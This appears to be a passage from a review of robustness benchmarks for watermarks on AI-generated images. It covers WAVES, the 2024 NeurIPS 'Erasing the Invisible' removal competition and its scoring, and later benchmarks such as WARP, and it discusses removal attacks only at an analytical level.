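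Identification was usually harder than detection. With one million users, the owner identified the right user for 25.8% of Tree-Ring images, 76.6% of StegaStamp images and 0% of Stable Signature images after a single diffusion regeneration. Under JPEG compression, Tree-Ring's identification accuracy fell to 70.0%, while its detection rate was 92.9%.

| Attack | Tree-Ring | Stable Signature | StegaStamp |
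|---|---|---|---|
| Single diffusion regeneration | 0.258 | 0.000 | 0.766 |
| Rotation | 0.131 | 0.400 | 0.288 |
| Grey-box embedding attack | 0.259 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| Surrogate: two users' marked images | 0.343 | 0.991 | 1.000 |

The Tree-Ring results may be too optimistic. To save computation, An and colleagues embedded one user's message in every image, so the accuracy depends on how distinctive that user's rings were. They drew the other users' messages at random and repeated the draw ten times. Yeh and colleagues write that Tree-Ring performs much worse at identification because it can hold so little information, which agrees with the earlier RingID study.

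### Limits of the tests

None of the attackers in WAVES knew the watermarking method. An and colleagues acknowledge that this knowledge could make adversarial attacks more effective, and the competition that followed gave it to some attackers. All the surrogate detectors in WAVES also used the same network architecture, ResNet18. An attack developed on a surrogate may fail if the real detector works very differently, so attacks using a better-chosen surrogate could still succeed against Stable Signature and StegaStamp, despite their near-perfect scores.

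### The design advice and later tests of it

An and colleagues warn companies not to combine a watermark with a publicly available VAE, and give DALL·E 3 as an example of a commercial generator that uses one. Their results support the warning for Tree-Ring, whose average TPR was roughly twice as high when the attacker had to use a different encoder. A private VAE would help less with identification, where attacks using two other public VAEs still reduced accuracy to 0.540 and 0.692. It also wouldn't protect Stable Signature, because diffusion regeneration removed that watermark without any knowledge of the generator.

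WAVES also recommends training watermarks on more kinds of distortion. In an internal test, adding blur and rotation to the training of Stable Signature's extractor made the mark more robust to both but slightly reduced image quality. In *WARP* (Abud, Yakushev and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 32 watermarks and 34 attacks, the newer watermarks that combined robustness with good image quality had generally had more varied or more demanding training. These watermarks also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training.

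Rotation was still a common cause of failure in WARP, even among watermarks that handled compression and noise well. Those with a built-in way to realign the picture before reading the mark did better, which suggests that more varied training alone may not be enough. StegaStamp was still the most robust of the watermarks added to finished pictures, but Abud and colleagues found that it changed the pictures much more than newer ones did. Regeneration with a more recent image generator almost erased most marks of this type. StegaStamp's high scores against regeneration in 2024 may therefore be partly due to the older model An and colleagues used.

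For Tree-Ring, An and colleagues suggest a more accurate way of working back to the starting noise, but Yeh and colleagues found that using more steps reduced the error only slightly. They argue that researchers should abandon watermarks in the latent representation and mark finished pictures instead. Their formula doesn't justify such a strong conclusion, because it gives the most that an attack can move the key, which can show that a mark will survive but not that it will fail. Abud and colleagues' results for regeneration are also evidence against it, since Gaussian Shading and MaXsive, two newer methods that mark the starting noise, survived much better than watermarks on finished pictures.

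Another suggestion is error correction, which adds redundant bits so that the owner can reconstruct a damaged message. The evidence here is only indirect. Longer messages made detection more robust up to a point, partly because a smaller share of their bits has to match. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, that share is 80% for a 30-bit message (24 bits) but only about 60% for a 256-bit message. However, a watermark with 1,024 bits did no better than others with 256, probably because each bit is harder to protect when more of them share an image. Error correction also can't recover a message that an attack has reduced to random bits, as regeneration seems to do to Stable Signature.

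The last suggestion, combining several watermarks in one picture, has received the most attention since. Petrov, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *On the Coexistence and Ensembling of Watermarks*, found that various open-source watermarks could share an image with only minor effects on its quality and on how well each mark could be read. *Made to Measure* (2026) reports a test of three watermarks on 100 images, without attacks, in which every mark remained readable in every order of embedding.

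However, watermarks aren't guaranteed to be compatible. In *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026), adding a second watermark lowered bit accuracy by less than one percentage point for one generative model but by seven to eight points for another. In *Signpost Watermarking*, Agarwal, Asnani and Collomosse (2026) note that designers don't normally train watermarks to coexist, so any compatibility is luck, and that training for it improves the result. Abud and colleagues add that each extra mark changes the picture further, and that applying the same method twice usually erases the first mark.

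Combining two watermarks helps only where their weaknesses differ. Adding StegaStamp to Stable Signature should help against regeneration, but the 2024 results give little reason to expect the pair to withstand strong rotation. If the owner flags an image whenever either detector finds a mark, the false alarms of both detectors add up, so each would need a stricter threshold than in WAVES.

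## The 2024 competition and later use of the benchmark

An and colleagues chose the WAVES attacks in advance, and none of the attacks used feedback from the real detector. Later in 2024, several of the same researchers ran a public competition without these restrictions, called Erasing the Invisible, as part of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Teams received watermarked images and tried to remove the watermarks without spoiling the pictures. The organisers write on the competition's website that WAVES inspired it (Erasing the Invisible, 2024).

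*Erasing the Invisible*, the programme entry by Ding, Rabbani and colleagues, lists 17 organisers for the competition, seven of whom had co-written WAVES. Two others, Xuandong Zhao and Mehrdad Saberi, were the lead authors of attack papers from 2023 that An and colleagues had compared.

The organisers measured detection as WAVES does, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and image quality with the same eight metrics. They also used versions of two of the three watermarks tested in WAVES. Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues (2025) report in *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* that half the images in one track carried a modified StegaStamp and the other half a variant of Tree-Ring.

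### What the organisers changed

A fixed list of attacks can only test a watermark against those attacks. The competition was open to anyone, and teams could invent attacks, combine them and adapt them to the images they received.

The 2024 competition had two tracks. In the black-box track, teams learned nothing about the watermarks. The organisers of Erasing the Invisible say this reflects common practice in industry, where companies keep their methods confidential. In the beige-box track, each image came with a label naming its watermarking method, but the organisers withheld the method's parameters and the model that had generated the image.

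In the beige-box track, attackers know the watermarking method but don't have the generator. This differs from WAVES's similarly named grey-box setting, where attackers have the generator's VAE encoder but don't know the method.

Security engineers often assume that attackers will learn how a system works and that only its key will stay secret, because a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked method. Cao and colleagues build this assumption, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, into their definition of a watermarking system. By that standard, the beige-box track is the more important test.

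Teams in both tracks also received scores from the real detector, up to five times a day. A team could have made up to 265 submissions per track over the 53-day submission phase, although the average team made only about nine in all. Each score covered the whole set of images, so teams couldn't tell which ones had passed, but this was still more information than any attacker in WAVES had. Cao and colleagues treat access to a detector's answers as a separate advantage for attackers, and note that more informative answers make attacks much easier to improve. The black-box results therefore apply best to a company that lets the public check images, and may overstate the danger to one that keeps its detector private.

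This feedback made the quality metrics easier to game. The organisers had published the metrics in a practice kit, as they explain in Erasing the Invisible's *Competition 101*, so a team could tune an attack to score well without making the picture look any better. Human judges therefore chose the winners. Teams also had to show the organisers their methods and code before receiving a prize.

### A smaller test than planned

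NeurIPS's announcement, *Erasing the Invisible*, described a competition running from 18 July to 31 October. Teams were to develop their attacks on 10,000 images, and the organisers would then evaluate the attacks on 50,000. The actual competition had 300 images per track. The organisers opened registration and a warm-up phase on 31 July, postponed the start of submissions twice, and accepted them from 16 September to 7 November. The prize money grew from $3,000 to $7,000, of which $5,100 was for the black-box track.

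Because the set was reduced to 300 images, a team could treat each one individually, which is hardly possible with 50,000. There was also no separate final set to show whether an attack worked on images the team hadn't practised on. The competition is therefore good evidence of what a determined attacker can do to a few hundred chosen images, but weaker evidence about automatic removal at scale.

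### How the scoring worked

The organisers set the detection threshold by running each detector on 10,000 unmarked images. WAVES used 5,000 for each of its image collections, so the competition's threshold depends a little less on a few unusual images. The detection score A is the share of attacked images that the detector still flags as watermarked.

The quality score Q is a weighted sum of the eight metrics. Serzhenko, Khaertdinova and colleagues (2025), in *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm*, who also entered the competition, give it as

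Q = 0.00153·FID + 0.00507·CLIP-FID − 0.00222·PSNR − 0.113·SSIM − 0.0988·NMI + 0.341·LPIPS + 0.0450·ΔAesthetics − 0.144·ΔArtifacts,

where the last two terms are the changes in the ratings for attractiveness and visible flaws. The weights differ so much partly because the metrics use different units. PSNR is typically in the tens, for example, while SSIM is at most 1. WAVES's normalized quality degradation is also a weighted sum of the raw metrics, plus a constant. The competition's formula probably has a constant too, which Serzhenko and colleagues left out, because without one a barely altered picture would get a negative score. The published scores are all positive.

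The total score combines the two:

total = √(A² + Q²).

The total score is the straight-line distance from the point of zero detection and zero damage on WAVES's plot of the two, so lower is better. The winner of the black-box track had a detection score of 0.043 and a quality score of 0.136, and √(0.043² + 0.136²) = 0.143, which matches the published total. The formula also reproduces the other five totals that Shamshad and colleagues list. The table adds the number of images, out of 300, that each detection score represents.

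| Track | Rank | Detection | Images still detected | Quality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 1 | 0.043 | 13 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| Black-box | 2 | 0.063 | 19 | 0.158 | 0.170 |
| Black-box | 3 | 0.087 | 26 | 0.177 | 0.197 |
| Beige-box | 1 | 0.037 | 11 | 0.153 | 0.157 |
| Beige-box | 2 | 0.050 | 15 | 0.176 | 0.183 |
| Beige-box | 3 | 0.127 | 38 | 0.222 | 0.256 |

This score avoids a problem with WAVES's ranking, which can place an attack first because it causes a small early drop in detection. Under this score, an attack that leaves most watermarks readable can't get a low total, however little it harms the image.

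Among the best teams, however, the total depends mostly on image quality. If the black-box winner had removed every mark with the same damage to the images, its total would have fallen only from 0.143 to 0.136. Between an early version of their beige-box entry and the final one, Shamshad and colleagues let detection rise from 0.023 to 0.037 but reduced the damage from 0.192 to 0.153, which lowered the total from 0.193 to 0.157. The winning detection scores may therefore understate how many marks these teams could have removed.

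### Results of the competition

The competition drew 298 teams and 2,722 submissions, according to the organisers' report, *A Technical Report on "Erasing the Invisible"* (Ding, An and colleagues). On average, the top five teams in the two tracks removed the watermark from at least 89% of the images while maintaining good image quality. A watermark counted as removed if the detector no longer flagged the image at the 0.1% threshold, so the detector might still have flagged some of these images at a looser threshold.

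A team from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi won both tracks. One of its six members was Nils Lukas, whose adaptive attacks An and colleagues had left out of WAVES. On detection, the winners led the runners-up by only six images in the black-box track and four in the beige-box track. A different set of 300 images could have reversed the order on detection alone, but the winners also damaged the images less.

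Attackers who knew the method defeated a variant of StegaStamp, a watermark that had withstood most of WAVES's generic attacks. Serzhenko and colleagues report that the detector found no mark in any of the 150 StegaStamp images they attacked, at a damage score of 0.130. In WAVES, no attack lowered StegaStamp's TPR to 0.95 until the damage reached about 0.33. The two damage scales may differ somewhat, but the gap is large. A total score of 0.130 would have won the track, but Serzhenko and colleagues finished fifth, so this result must cover only the StegaStamp half of the images.

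StegaStamp's high scores in WAVES are therefore evidence of robustness against attackers who don't know which watermark was used. The organisers had changed StegaStamp's parameters and kept them secret, as a company using it might, but this wasn't enough to protect it.

At each of the top three ranks, the total was higher (worse) in the beige-box track than in the black-box track, even though beige-box teams knew more about the watermarking method. The tracks used separate sets of images, and the black-box track offered more prize money, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of knowing the method. It does suggest that hiding the method gives limited protection against skilled attackers who can check their progress.

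Ding and colleagues also released the competition's images, evaluation tools and results. Other researchers can therefore build on the competition more easily than on WAVES, whose images were still unreleased in August 2026.

### Toolkits and benchmarks since WAVES

In a survey that first appeared in October 2025, Cao and colleagues call WAVES the first comprehensive benchmark for the robustness of image watermarks. That is fair for the period of AI image generators, although Kutter and Petitcolas had proposed a common test in 1999. Cao and colleagues particularly value the plots that show detection and image quality together. They also describe commercial systems such as Google's SynthID. An and colleagues tested none of these systems, so WAVES provides no direct evidence about the watermarks that the largest companies use.

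Other researchers have since built larger or more specialised benchmarks. Abud and colleagues compare several of them with their own, WARP. The table uses their counts, except for the number of attacks in WAVES, where it uses An and colleagues' count of 26. Abud and colleagues count 20, perhaps because some of the 26 are variants of one another.

| Benchmark or toolkit | Watermarks | Released after January 2025 | Attacks |
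|---|---|---|---|
| WAVES | 5 | 0 | 26 |
| W-Bench | 11 | 2 | 13 |
| MarkDiffusion | 9 | 5 | 9 |
| WIBE | 17 | 2 | 23 |
| WARP | 32 | 9 | 34 |

Unlike WAVES, W-Bench tests whether a watermark survives when someone edits all or part of a picture with AI, or turns it into a video. Many people make these changes without thinking about the watermark, so the tests matter even to a company that isn't worried about deliberate removal.

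MarkDiffusion is an open-source toolkit for watermarks that latent diffusion models add during generation, especially those embedded in the starting noise, such as Tree-Ring. It gives researchers a common way to run the methods, measure them and visualise how they work. Abud and colleagues point out that it is mainly meant to make the methods easy to use and doesn't include a large comparison of them.

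Abud and colleagues developed WARP from the WIBE toolkit. WIBE's guide, *Quick start*, from the Russian system programming institute ISP RAS, describes a circular chart of each watermark's average TPR@0.1%FPR, much like WAVES's radar chart. Two of the researchers behind the competition's StegaStamp entry, Irina Serzhenko and Anastasia Antsiferova, later helped to write WARP.

WARP uses a false positive rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the rate in WAVES. Abud and colleagues could set it this low because, for watermarks that carry a message, they calculated the threshold with the binomial formula instead of counting false alarms on unmarked images. This saved a lot of computation in a study that already processed more than 2.8 million images. But if the formula's assumptions are wrong for some of WARP's 32 watermarks, as they first were for Stable Signature, the real false positive rates differ, and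 the comparison favours the watermarks with more false alarms.

### Criticism of WAVES

Abud and colleagues mainly object to WAVES's narrow and ageing selection of watermarks. They write that it evaluated only three. The revised version has five, but all of them predate 2024. Abud and colleagues also note that WAVES's public code fully implements fewer watermarks than the paper covers, which makes it harder to add a new method and compare it with the old ones under the same conditions.

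Abud and colleagues also object that existing benchmarks usually test simple distortions and leave out adaptive removal. The first criticism is unfair to WAVES, because more than half of its attacks are regenerations or adversarial attacks, and Abud and colleagues reuse its embedding attack in WARP. WAVES does leave out adaptive removal, though, and the competition showed how much this omission mattered for StegaStamp.

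WAVES also does not test the effect of adding a second watermark on top of the first, as when a website marks every picture that its users upload. In WARP, this had almost no effect on watermarks added during generation, except for one method that carries only 10 bits. The effect on watermarks added to finished pictures varied much more.

Pixel comparisons poorly measure the damage from rotation and cropping, so Abud and colleagues also used models that rate the attacked image without comparing it to the original. WAVES includes two such ratings, but they make up only a quarter of its quality score.

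Abud and colleagues repeated their WARP tests on five image collections with different resolutions, and the watermarks ranked in largely the same order on each. A ranking based on a few collections, like WAVES's, may therefore also hold for other images.

Some researchers have adopted WAVES's principles but not its metrics. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026), a study of images that carry two watermarks, cites WAVES for the rule that a test must consider image quality as well as watermark removal. Yet it measures removal by bit accuracy, which An and colleagues had rejected, and quality by LPIPS alone. The attack in that study, UnMarker, uses LPIPS to limit how much it changes an image, so the metric may understate the damage, a problem the competition's human judges were meant to catch.

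Neither WAVES nor the competition checks whether removing a watermark leaves traces of its own. If it does, a platform could treat those traces as a sign of tampering, so an attack with an excellent score might still fail in practice.

Newer work also separates the question of whether a watermark survives normal handling from whether it resists deliberate removal, which WAVES combines in one chart. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) presents a benchmark for watermarks and fingerprints that link a file to a record of its origin. Its watermark tests cover only routine processing such as compression, resizing and cropping, and it explicitly makes no claim about security against a motivated attacker. Such tests may be enough for a company that wants its labels to stay intact as pictures move between websites, but a company that expects deliberate removal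 also needs tests in which the attacker knows the watermarking method.
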